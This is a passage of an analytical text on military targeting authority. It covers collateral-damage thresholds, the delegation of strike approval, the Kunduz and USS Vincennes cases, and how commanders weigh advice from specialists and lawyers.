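In this table, urgency does not always move authority to a lower level. Both kinds of missile take priority over all planned targets, yet a strike on the launcher needs approval from a more senior commander. NATO deals with the urgency partly by setting out the kind of target, the acceptable risk and the officer to call in advance, so that officer has only the facts of the particular case to judge. NATO still advises commanders to delegate authority to the lowest practical level, but accepts that they may have to keep it for political reasons.

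In a coalition, each government can also set its own limit on civilian harm. Its representative at headquarters can veto the use of that country's forces against a target that NATO has cleared. One ally's pilots may therefore attack a building that another ally's pilots must leave alone.

### How an estimate changes who decides

A *collateral damage estimate* is a specialist's estimate of the harm an attack may do to civilians and civilian objects. US analysts work through up to five levels of scrutiny, and NATO uses the same method. Broadly, an analyst who finds nothing protected at risk at one level can stop there, and otherwise continues to the next. Only the fifth level produces an estimate of casualties. For the commander, a higher level mainly indicates that the decision may belong to someone more senior.

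The thresholds in the following example are invented. Suppose that a directive assigns the approval of planned attacks like this:

| Expected civilian deaths (invented) | Who may approve (invented) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Brigade commander |
| 1 to 3 | Division commander |
| 4 to 10 | Task-force commander |
| More than 10 | Defence minister |

A brigade wants to attack a warehouse that holds rockets. The brigade's analyst believes the building is empty at night and estimates 0 civilian deaths, so the brigade commander may approve the attack. That afternoon a drone operator notices laundry on a line behind the warehouse, and the brigade learns that a watchman lives there with his family. The analyst raises the estimate to 4. The brigade commander may be as convinced as before that the attack is justified, but the decision now belongs to the task-force commander, because neither she nor the division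 commander above her may approve an attack with that estimate.

The analyst has no position authority over any of these officers, but the analyst's estimate of civilian harm has determined which of them decides. This is a stronger influence than advice, which a commander can reject. When US intelligence agencies review a proposed target and doubt that it is what the planners think, their doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to attack it. An estimate of civilian harm above the theatre's criteria does restrict that authority, because the case then has to go to Washington.

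Everyone involved therefore has a reason to care about the assumptions behind the number. The estimate of 4 might assume that four of the watchman's six relatives sleep at home. If the analyst had assumed three, the division commander would have decided. The brigade's staff could also choose another hour or a smaller weapon until the estimate returned to 0. That is how the system should work if the family is safer, but if only the assumptions have changed, the staff have evaded the approval requirement.

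A reviewer can tell the difference only if the analyst has recorded each estimate and the reason for each change. NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and of the advice behind them. A force could go further and tell the higher commander whenever an estimate crosses a threshold and then crosses back.

Even when expected deaths are estimated honestly, the figure doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. The certain loss of two lives and a one-in-ten chance of killing twenty people both count as two expected deaths. Under the invented table, both strikes would go to the division commander, although many people would want someone more senior to consider the second. The thresholds also apply to each strike separately. Twenty strikes with three expected deaths each would total sixty expected deaths, and nobody above the division would have to approve any of the strikes.

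The most serious gap is that analysts estimate the harm to civilians around a target on the assumption that planners have identified the target correctly. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their instruction in 2015, they reworded the analyst's first question to reflect that identification is not primarily the analyst's job. At Uruzgan the commander believed that the vehicles held only armed men, so an estimate for an attack on an otherwise empty road could have been zero. A mistaken identification can therefore lead to a low estimate, which leaves the decision at a low level of command, where fewer people are likely to catch the mistake.

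### Changing the level during a war

Commanders can change these limits during a campaign. In April 2016 Colonel Steve Warren, spokesman for the US-led coalition against ISIS, announced a change he called "incremental". Until then, the commander of US Central Command, who was responsible for American operations across the Middle East, had decided how much risk to accept in a strike that might cause civilian casualties. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the commander of the task force fighting ISIS, or his deputy, could now make that decision.

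The decision stayed with very senior officers, and the task-force commander could give each case more attention because he had only one campaign to run. A Pentagon spokesman said that the change made the coalition "faster and more agile" and that its standards for avoiding civilian casualties had not changed. Both statements can be true, but a standard such as "acceptable risk" depends a good deal on who applies it. An officer under daily pressure to win the campaign may accept a risk that a more distant officer would refuse. It is hard to tell from later casualty figures whether this happened, because the coalition went on to fight in the crowded cities of Mosul and Raqqa.

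Israel made a much larger change on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked it, according to a December 2024 New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation reported that an order gave mid-ranking officers the authority to attack thousands of militants and military sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and had rarely been allowed to risk 10 or more. Other reporting says a program called Lavender supplied many of the targets' names.

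The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, and that the conflict was unprecedented because of the scale of the attack and because Hamas hid among civilians and in tunnels. The newspaper reported that the military tightened some of the rules from November.

The coalition against ISIS had announced a change in who could accept a risk. The reported Israeli order lowered the rank of the approver, widened the range of targets and raised the permitted number of deaths on the same day. Each change increased the effect of the others. A limit of 20 deaths allows far more deaths in total when many officers apply it to thousands of ordinary fighters than when a few generals apply it to a handful of senior commanders.

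### How much approval can stay at the top

The strongest argument for delegating approval is that a minister would not have time to review every strike in a large campaign. According to some reports, the US carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first twelve hours of the 2026 campaign, or about one every 48 seconds. A minister who spent ten minutes on each strike would need 50 hours to review a single day's strikes if there were 300 of them.

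RUSI's researchers conclude that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes, especially against targets that appear unexpectedly. British commanders, civil servants and ministers have grown used to being closely involved in sensitive operations. Their involvement was mostly manageable when planners had weeks or months to prepare a strike, but it would not be in a war with hundreds of strikes a day and unreliable communications.

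The researchers think that the existing procedures for assigning authority are adequate and that the problem is habit and culture. They warn that junior commanders with delegated authority would inevitably cause some serious civilian harm or provoke the enemy to escalate, and that ministers would bear the political consequences of actions outside their control. An official at the Ministry of Defence told them that evidence of damage now appears instantly on social media and leads to demands for ministers to account for it. Ministers may therefore become less willing to accept risk just when the fighting requires them to delegate more.

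Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, argues more forcefully for delegation. He recalls that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025), he calls for governments to delegate authority before a war starts and to adjust it as the fighting changes, like a "command rheostat". He would still keep tight control over some strategic targets, because attacking them could bring a nuclear response.

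Hart works for Oracle, which sells cloud computing. Four companies with defence business, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the RUSI research. RUSI says it keeps its independence, and its researchers do criticise official enthusiasm for speed. The team behind Britain's planned digital targeting network holds that legal and ethical checks must "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The researchers reject this principle, arguing that checks inherently take time.

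There are good reasons to keep approval with a higher headquarters when the number of strikes allows it. A higher headquarters can see the total harm from many strikes, and it knows more about allies, negotiations and the danger of escalation. It is also less likely to be under fire, so it has less reason to overstate the need for force. Weapons once used in the immediate battle now reach much further, as the RUSI researchers point out, so a fairly junior officer's decision can have strategic effects.

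Requiring approval from a senior official does not guarantee restraint, though. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved all of them. The rule may have led planners to drop or redesign the worst proposals before they reached him, but the approval figures alone cannot show that.

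The arithmetic is a good argument for letting a battalion commander approve an attack on an artillery piece in an empty field, but a poor one for letting the same officer approve an attack on a power station or an occupied block of flats, because such targets are fewer and usually stay where they are. The RUSI researchers suggest that ministers could set more precise limits instead of simply accepting more risk. That seems the better option, and ministers could start on it in peacetime.

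### When a limit becomes a permission

A casualty threshold determines who may approve an attack, but not whether the attack is lawful or wise, because proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. Three civilian deaths may be excessive if the target is one rifleman, but not if it is a missile about to hit a city. NATO therefore tells the task-force commander to judge whether the harm would be excessive even when it falls within the approved level. Under the 2018 US doctrine, the decision to approve a strike or refer it upwards may not be based on casualty estimates alone.

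Officers might still treat the number as permission, because checking whether an estimate is below 10 takes a moment, while weighing lives against a military advantage is difficult and uncomfortable. They may also assume that whoever set the limit has already done the weighing. The New York Times reported that on 8 October 2023 the Israeli military limited the number of civilians its strikes could endanger to 500 a day, and dropped the limit two days later. Military officials described the limit as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill.

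One partial safeguard would be to make the approving officer write down the expected military advantage next to the casualty estimate. If a strike were expected to kill three people, the officer would have to explain why the target was worth those deaths, and could not justify the strike merely by noting that the casualty limit was ten.

### Urgent exceptions

Every system for approving strikes needs an exception for emergencies, because soldiers under fire cannot wait for the usual process. But the commander who wants the strike is often the one who declares the emergency. If declaring one brings aircraft sooner and removes the need for higher approval, commanders have a reason to do it even when the situation doesn't qualify.

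There are signs that this happened in the war against ISIS. The New York Times reported in November 2021 that by late 2018 an American special operations unit in Syria was justifying about 80 per cent of its strikes as self-defence, according to an Air Force officer who had reviewed them. The figure does not prove that the unit misused the exception, since its local allies were in heavy fighting, but at that rate the exception had become the normal procedure.

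### The Kunduz tankers

The best-documented case is from northern Afghanistan. On the evening of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, feared the fighters would use the tankers as bombs against his troops. Meanwhile, the fighters were trying to lighten the trucks, and people from nearby villages came to collect the fuel.

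An American bomber found the tankers around midnight but soon had to leave. To get other aircraft, Klein and his air controller, a sergeant who spoke to the pilots by radio, reported "troops in contact", meaning that friendly soldiers were fighting the enemy. There were no friendly soldiers at the sandbank. Two American F-15 fighters arrived shortly after one o'clock.

The phrase affected both who could approve the strike and how soon the aircraft came. A commander whose troops were in contact could call for an air attack on his own authority. An attack on two trucks stuck in a river would normally have gone through a higher headquarters, where other officers could have asked why it could not wait. General McChrystal, by then the commander of all NATO forces in Afghanistan, had tightened the rules on air strikes two months earlier to reduce civilian deaths.

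The F-15 crews had doubts and asked whether the people around the tankers were an imminent threat. The air controller said that they were. The crews offered more than once to fly low over the sandbank to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. The people were only dots on the aircraft's infrared video, so Klein relied on a single Afghan informant, who was in touch with the base by telephone, to identify them. Klein had this one source asked at least seven times whether civilians were present, and each time he answered that there were only insurgents.

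At 1.49 a.m. on 4 September, the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs. Nobody has established how many people died, and estimates run as high as 142. Without accepting legal liability, Germany later made payments for 91 people killed and 11 injured.

The pilots deferred to Klein's position authority as ground commander, although they could see the scene better than he could and had an alternative with little downside. But they could not check from the air whether the emergency was real, and once he had declared it, nobody else was responsible for checking. A duty officer at a higher headquarters could have asked where the troops in contact were.

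German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation of Klein and the sergeant in April 2010. They found that when Klein gave the order, he was convinced that only insurgents were at the tankers, so he lacked the intent required for a war crime. Abdul Hanan, an Afghan who had lost two sons, aged eight and twelve, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the investigation had been ineffective.

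In *Hanan v. Germany*, decided on 16 February 2021, a majority of the court's Grand Chamber held that Germany had a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to investigate the deaths, even though they happened in Afghanistan. One reason was that Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers there, so the Afghan authorities could not prosecute them. The judges held unanimously that the investigation had met the Convention's requirements. The prosecutors had been able to check Klein's account against recorded radio traffic and the aircraft's infrared images, and a German parliamentary inquiry had added public scrutiny.

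Hanan had complained only about the investigation, so the court did not rule on whether the air strike was lawful or whether Klein should have sent the decision to a higher headquarters.

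## Weighing specialist advice in a headquarters

At Kunduz, Colonel Klein relied on one informant to tell him who was at the tankers. A higher headquarters could have given him intelligence analysts, targeting staff, weapons specialists and a lawyer. He would then have had to decide whom to believe, and how far, because each specialist knows only part of the matter, specialists sometimes disagree, and a commander cannot check most of what they tell him.

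### From several specialists to one recommendation

Suppose a division is planning to bomb a building. An intelligence analyst identifies who uses it. Targeting staff check the building against the no-strike list and work out what an attack would achieve. A weapons specialist chooses the bomb, the fuze and the angle of approach, another analyst estimates the harm to civilians, and a lawyer reviews the file. The commander then hears a short briefing and a recommendation.

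If the intelligence analyst mistakes a school for a barracks, the error misleads the other specialists as well as the analyst who estimates civilian harm. The weapons specialist will choose a bomb that suits a barracks, and the lawyer will consider whether it is lawful to attack one. Five people may sign the file even though only one person has judged what the building is.

The US Army's planning procedure starts when a headquarters receives a mission. The staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, analyse and compare them, and recommend one. Once the commander approves, the staff write the orders. Smith, an Army major, points out in the monograph *Incorporating Feedback Into the Military Decisionmaking Process to Improve Decisionmaking Performance* (1998) that the procedure requires the commander to take part only in the mission analysis and the approval. Between those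 steps, the officer who runs the staff may direct the work alone.

A staff officer who prepares options for the commander can gain real authority without any right to give the final order. If he drops an option before the briefing, the commander cannot choose it. A specialist also gains authority when nobody else in the room understands the subject well enough to argue. Both can gain this influence without wanting it. For example, a tired commander who has never had reason to doubt his weapons specialist will probably stop asking questions.

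All the options a staff presents can also contain the same mistake. Smith describes a recurring problem at the Army's National Training Center, where battalions planned attacks without comparing the ammunition they would need with what they would get. Supply officers could have obtained the figures but did not analyse them, so the staff recommended plans that assumed enough ammunition. Units discovered the shortage too late to rearm without interrupting the mission. A commander can partly protect himself by asking which options the staff rejected and which facts all the remaining options depend on.

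### Janowitz on persuasion and skill

In *Sociology and the Military Establishment* (1959), the American sociologist Morris Janowitz made the commander's dependence on specialists central to his account of the postwar American forces. He argued that the formal rule, under which the commander decides and the staff only advise, may have worked adequately while weapons changed slowly. As technology grew more complex, the commander no longer knew enough to assess his technical subordinates, but he still had to answer for their work.

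The higher commander used staff specialists to supervise technical work in the units below him, although the formal rules gave them no authority there. A specialist exceeded his authority if he gave instructions to a lower unit, but failed his own commander if he held back. The lower unit's commander weakened his own authority if he let the specialist intervene. If he refused, he had to supervise work that he often did not understand.

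Janowitz supported this with a survey of 2,500 Air Force officers by Samuel Stouffer, Andrew Henry and Edgar Borgatta. The researchers asked when a staff officer should deal directly with the staff of a lower unit rather than go through its commander. For a maintenance or supply problem that had come up for the first time, 77 per cent favoured the direct route. Support fell to 31 per cent if the problem was seriously affecting the unit's main mission, and to 15 per cent if such a problem had also come up several times before.

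Janowitz concluded that military authority was moving from "domination" towards "manipulation". He used "domination" to mean giving explicit instructions, backed by threats, without explaining their purpose. "Manipulation", a term he admitted sounded morally reprehensible, meant influencing people through group persuasion and shared goals, as when a leader explains the reasons for an order. He attributed the change to technology, because the members of an aircrew or a submarine's crew depend on one another's skill, which gives each of them some power that threats cannot remove.

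He called the new forms of authority highly unstable, and warned that subordinates might see persuasion as a sham unless officers had long training in it. Many senior officers also feared that group discussion would undermine command. In *Military Mission* (1960), an excerpt from the book in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he writes that traditional leaders "must share power with experts", but also that combat limits how closely armed forces can resemble civilian organisations. Officers still took as their model the commander who can organise specialists, rather than the engineer.

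Other objections concern Janowitz's evidence. He says that much of the book consists of hypotheses based on personal experience. His figures show that purely military jobs fell from 93.2 per cent of the Army's enlisted posts in the Civil War to 28.8 per cent in 1954, but an army can employ many mechanics and clerks and still command them by threats. He also relied on S. L. A. Marshall's claim that fewer than a quarter of American soldiers fired their weapons in battle. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported finding no sign that Marshall had collected the statistics.

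The German army of the Second World War is also an awkward example for Janowitz, who attributed its effectiveness to persuasion and group cohesion. The historian Omer Bartov later argued that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed the small groups that cohesion depended on, and that brutal discipline, including some 15,000 executions, helped to hold the army together. If Bartov is right, a technically advanced army can rely heavily on domination. These objections do not refute Janowitz's narrower point that a commander must answer for specialists he cannot assess.

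### The dispute over collective command

The British sociologist Anthony King studies how generals have commanded divisions since the First World War in *Command: The Twenty-First-Century General* (2019). King argues that a twentieth-century division usually fought on a narrow front, and one general could direct the battle himself. A modern division may have to fight, manage air and cyber support, work with local politicians and rebuild a town, all over a much larger area. One person can't make all the decisions, so the general shares them with deputies, senior staff and subordinate commanders, which King calls "collective command". His examples include James Mattis's Marine division in Iraq in 2003 and Nick Carter's headquarters in Kandahar in 2009 and 2010.

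In King's account, the general still defines the mission and carries the responsibility for it, but his colleagues manage much of the rest. They can do so without constant instructions because they share professional training and an understanding of what he wants.

Jim Storr, a retired British officer, argues in *Something Rotten* (2022) that headquarters have become too big and too slow, and produce long plans that their subordinates do not need. Divisions in the Second World War fought with a few dozen staff officers. King treats the growth of staffs mainly as a response to complex operations, but Storr thinks the extra people create much of the complexity, because each new branch has to coordinate with all the others. He would cut staffs sharply and expect commanders to decide quickly.

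Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, also defends the role of the individual commander in *Command* (2022), which covers conflicts from Korea to Ukraine. Staffs, allies and politicians shape the decisions he describes, but somebody still has to choose between incompatible options and answer for the choice. He does not defend commanders who listen to nobody, and he attributes some of the worst decisions in the book, including Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, partly to leaders whose subordinates were afraid to contradict them.

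King's archival research, interviews and observation of headquarters at work are good evidence that real authority is now widely shared in a division. They do not show that shared decisions are more accurate, and Storr has no controlled comparison for small staffs either. The arrangement King describes seems sensible for supply, movement and liaison. Approving a strike is different because a court or an inquiry will need to know who made the judgement, and a team that reached it together may not be able to say.

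### Testing how leaders use advice

Psychologists have measured accuracy only in the laboratory. In 1986 the Swedish researchers Berndt Brehmer and Roger Hagafors asked people to act as leaders and make an estimate from the judgements of three experts. The researchers made up the judgements to control how accurate each expert was. When the experts were equally good, leaders correctly gave them equal weight. When one was worse, leaders relied on him less, but still too much, according to Smith. In *Decision Making in Teams*, Ilgen, Major and colleagues drew the general lesson that leaders found it hard to learn to make good decisions through a staff. Dividing the problem among experts had not clearly made it simpler.

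Ilgen and Major worked with John Hollenbeck at Michigan State University, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for their research. They built a computer exercise for teams of four, with a leader on an aircraft carrier and three subordinates on a cruiser, a surveillance aircraft and at a coastal air-defence station. When an unidentified aircraft appeared, the team had to judge how threatening it was from nine pieces of information, such as its speed, altitude and angle of flight. Each subordinate could measure only five of the nine and had to ask colleagues for the rest. The subordinates sent their judgements to the leader, who decided for the team. Everyone then saw how good the decision had been.

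The researchers had taught the teams the rules for combining the information, so every aircraft had a correct answer, and the researchers could separate three possible sources of error.

| Measure | Meaning | Example of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Team informity | How much of the relevant information the members obtained | Nobody asked the cruiser for the altitude |
| Staff validity | How well the subordinates' judgements predicted the correct answer | The cruiser had the altitude but misjudged what it meant |
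| Hierarchical sensitivity | How close the leader's weighting of each subordinate was to the best weighting | The leader followed the cruiser although the coastal station was usually right |

Researchers can infer how much weight a leader gives each subordinate's judgement without her stating it. They calculate, across many decisions, how far her answer moves when that subordinate's judgement changes.

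Hollenbeck's team published the theory behind these measures in 1995. In tests on 492 students, teams that scored higher on the measures made more accurate decisions. Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues then studied 380 people in 95 teams for *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (1998), and found that the measures accounted for over half of the variance in accuracy. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a team whose staff give good judgements and whose leader weights them well will almost always be accurate. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* argues from computer simulations of teams that two measures are enough, one for the accuracy of the members and one for the leader's weighting.

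The 1998 results on learning are more useful. Some teams learned only how good each decision had been. Others also received feedback on the process, such as which member had lacked information and how much weight the leader was giving to each subordinate, and these teams did better. Members' judgements improved with experience, but the leader's weighting was the one measure that did not simply improve with experience, and feedback on the process had a major effect on it. Leaders tended to give subordinates' advice too much weight in total and to spread that weight too evenly.

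Hollenbeck and colleagues also correctly predicted that leaders with better staffs would be worse at weighting each member's advice. Perhaps a leader whose advisers are usually right has few chances to learn which of them is best.

The participants were students in a university laboratory whose careers did not depend on pleasing the leader. An officer who has worked with the same intelligence chief for a year may weight his advice better than a student weights a stranger's, or may simply be more loyal to him. The larger difference is that the students saw the correct answer after every decision, while a commander who approves a strike on a house may never learn how many people were inside. If leaders who see the answers every time still need help to weight advice properly, commanders who rarely see them are likely to do worse.

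### An example with three advisers

Suppose a commander wants to know how many people are in a compound, and three advisers each give him an estimate. None of them tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The first adviser's errors have a variance of 1, so she is typically wrong by about one person. The other two advisers' errors each have a variance of 4, so they are typically wrong by about two people. The most senior adviser is one of these two.

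If the commander gives the advisers weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, the error variance of his combined estimate is

w₁² × 1 + w₂² × 4 + w₃² × 4.

The best weights are proportional to one divided by each adviser's variance, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Scaled to add up to 1, they are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth.

| How the commander combines the advice | Error variance |
|---|---|
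| Equal weights | 1.00 |
| Weights by accuracy | 0.67 |
| Follows only the best adviser | 1.00 |
| Follows only the senior adviser | 4.00 |
| Gives the two-thirds weight to one of the weaker advisers by mistake | 1.92 |

Deferring to rank is the worst choice here. The best weights reduce the error by a third compared with equal weights, but only if the commander knows who is most accurate. If he gives the two-thirds weight to the wrong person, he does much worse than with equal weights. Unequal weighting is therefore worthwhile only if he picks the right adviser at least 73 per cent of the time. A commander with no record of his advisers' past accuracy is probably better off weighting them equally, even though leaders in the experiments lost accuracy by doing so.

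Advisers' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the two weaker advisers got their figure from the same informant and so make exactly the same error. Equal weights then give that error two-thirds of the total weight, and the variance rises to 1.89. The commander would do better to ignore both of them. But two people who agree look more convincing to him than one who disagrees, so he needs to ask where each of them got the information.

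Averaging works for quantities such as distances and numbers of people, but not for deciding whether children were present at Uruzgan, where the screeners reported two children and a member of the drone crew had not seen them. Settling on one child would have been absurd. Wrongly doubting the screeners could also lead to deaths, whereas wrongly believing them would have caused some delay. In such a case, a commander who thinks an adviser is probably mistaken still has reason to look again, and the legal duty to take feasible precautions supports doing so.

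### The legal adviser

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on the law of armed conflict. Commanders do not need the adviser's approval to attack. If a lawyer tells an American commander that a strike would cause excessive harm to civilians, the commander may disagree and order it.

Few commanders would lightly override a lawyer's objection to a strike. The lawyer may have put the objection in writing, and other officers may have heard it. If the strike kills civilians, the commander will have to explain why he rejected the advice, and he cannot claim that nobody warned him. Subordinates who know of the objection may also hesitate to carry out the order. A lawyer who objects therefore has something close to a veto, although the lawyer's position gives no such right.

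On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone followed a convoy that Americans believed was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. *The New Yorker*, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2001 that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, declined to fire because his legal officer did not like the proposal. Later accounts differ about his reasons. If the report is right, Franks's lawyer had real authority over that strike, although Franks kept position authority.

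A lawyer who says that a strike is lawful means that the commander may order it, not that it is wise. Commanders can easily confuse the two, particularly if they want to attack. The opinion also depends on facts that the lawyer did not establish. A lawyer who reviewed a file describing the school at Minab as a military facility could have applied the law correctly and still cleared the attack.

The division between advising and deciding is less clear in practice. Craig Jones, a geographer, interviewed American and Israeli military lawyers for *The War Lawyers* (2020) and found that they were involved throughout the planning of strikes. A lawyer who objects to a daytime attack may suggest attacking at night or using a smaller bomb. This can save lives, and it gives planners a reason to consult the lawyer early. But it also makes the lawyer partly an author of the plan, and people find it harder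 to criticise a plan they helped write.

Legal advice is useful only if the lawyer can safely give an unwelcome answer. US law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that military lawyers give to commanders, and the lawyers can consult more senior lawyers outside the commander's staff. These protections did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from dismissing the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, when he said that he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks". A defence secretary may choose his senior advisers, and nobody has shown that the dismissals changed the advice on a particular strike. But a junior lawyer who is about to object to an attack now has a reason to consider how it might affect her career.

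### The USS Vincennes

Ilgen and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 as the most publicised team error. Their exercise closely resembles the task the ship's crew faced that day.

That morning the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had about seven minutes to decide what the aircraft was. He had the authority to defend his ship, and he told his superior at the task force what he intended to do. But he depended on specialists at consoles in a dark, noisy control room for the facts.

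Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio signals with a code. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but a crew member reported a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought his equipment had most likely picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A crew member also checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. After someone called the aircraft an F-14, others in the room began to interpret their own information to fit that identification. As the aircraft came closer, Rogers heard that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer recorded that it was climbing the whole time.

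An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The aircraft did not reply to radio warnings. Rogers then fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

The inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. Crew members fitted the evidence to the attack they expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". By the Michigan measures, the team had the relevant information, because the ship's sensors had worked, and the main failure was in the specialists' judgements. Rogers could have given more weight to the officer who disagreed, but the reports of a descending fighter must have seemed to confirm one another. Most of them followed from the same mistaken identification, so they were not independent, much as with the two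 advisers who had spoken to the same informant.

A quick check might have exposed the error. The captain's large screens did not display altitude, so he could not see at a glance that the aircraft was climbing, and the inquiry recommended changing the display. Commander David Carlson, whose frigate USS *Sides* was nearby, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but he wrote afterwards that he had not thought to press for a new identification. Carlson had no authority over Rogers, but he was a fellow captain with his own radar, so he was one of the few people whose errors would have been independent of those made on Rogers's ship.

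### Removing the advisers and keeping the authority

At Uruzgan and on the *Vincennes*, the specialists were present but poorly used. A government can also remove the specialists. In August 2022 the US Department of Defense adopted a plan with 133 actions for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It placed specialists in the regional commands to help commanders understand who was living around a target. Some of them acted as a "red team", a group whose job is to argue against a proposed strike.

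The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and nearly finished a shared data system. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. Defence organisations then stopped funding the data system and lost or reassigned many of the specialists, and the programme's steering committee stopped meeting.

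As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal, but officials had already acted on what they expected him to decide. One regional or functional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, and an official at another told DoD Inspector General staff that he did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The inspectors could document the loss of expertise but not an announced decision to remove it, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

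Their report describes a programme that already had problems before it was cut. Fifteen organisations had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not say until December 2024 which offices were responsible for which actions. These problems are reasons to repair the programme. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that the loss of money and staff increased the risk to American personnel and their missions.

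Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation that draws on memos and unnamed officials, reports that early in 2025 Hegseth asked the commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most. Two rejected all three options and asked to keep everything. A reader who saw only the nine answers might conclude that most commanders wanted a large cut, when they had not been offered the option of no cut. Superiors, like staff officers, can shape advice by choosing which options to list.

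Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine. It warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leaders called the programme redundant. Central Command had one specialist when the war with Iran began in February 2026.

There is no published finding that the cuts caused the strike on the school at Minab on the first day of the war, and the outdated entry in the target database was there for years while the programme was growing. But the specialists' work included the kind of local knowledge that might have revealed the error, so the cuts removed one chance to catch it, though nobody knows how good a chance.

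The lawfulness of the cuts is also disputed, because Congress requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate the centre. The inspectors wrote that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. But according to Army Times (2026), Representative Adam Smith told Army leaders that they were breaking the law, and Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* also describes the findings as violations. The policy chief rejected the inspectors' recommendation to draw up a compliance plan and said that reviews were under way.

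These changes reduced what a commander was likely to know, but not his authority to approve a strike or the legal duty to take feasible precautions. Because the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available to him, a force with fewer advisers may make more mistakes for which no individual commander is to blame.

In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, compared with just under 200 before the cuts. Defense One reports that the commanders supported him and that each regional command would be able to rebuild its staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre had meanwhile been developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, after losing most of its staff and scrapping a database of records.

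## Exercising judgement in companies, platoons and crews

Units below battalion have little or no staff, so whoever makes a decision also has to collect the facts and work out the options, sometimes in the few seconds before a car reaches a checkpoint. To find out who lives around a target, a platoon leader can ask his sergeant or use the radio, whereas a division commander can ask a specialist.

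Small-unit leaders usually see what they are deciding about, which is a large advantage. A squad leader can hear whether the people shouting behind a door sound angry or frightened, which a radio report rarely conveys. But he hears it from one position, often while tired and in danger. Close combat also falls outside NATO's targeting procedures, so no analyst estimates civilian harm before a squad returns fire, although the law of armed conflict binds the squad as much as it binds a general.

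Aircraft and tank crews have a further difficulty because each member watches a different instrument or piece of ground, and the most junior may be the only one who has noticed a problem.

### Recognising a situation

The US Army gives company and platoon leaders a short planning method called troop leading procedures, in which they do more or less alone what a staff does for a battalion. The method helps before an operation but much less once something unexpected happens. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues, with US Army funding, studied what experienced people do then by interviewing 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult fires. The commanders told Klein that they hardly ever compared options, though he had expected each of them to compare a favourite with one alternative. The researchers found signs of a side-by-side comparison in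 fewer than 12 per cent of the 156 decisions they examined.

Klein called what the commanders did *recognition-primed decision-making*. An experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows which details matter, what will probably happen next and what usually works. He then imagines carrying out the usual action in this place. He acts if he foresees no serious trouble; otherwise he adjusts the action or moves on to the next one that comes to mind. He takes the first that seems workable, without asking whether another would be better.

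A staff puts most of its effort into comparing courses of action, whereas most of the fire commander's skill lies in reading the situation. If he misreads it, he may choose a course of action that would work well only in a different situation.

A commander can avoid disaster by noticing when events don't match his expectations, as in the best-known case in Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998). A fire lieutenant led a hose crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered his men out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in a basement he had not known about.

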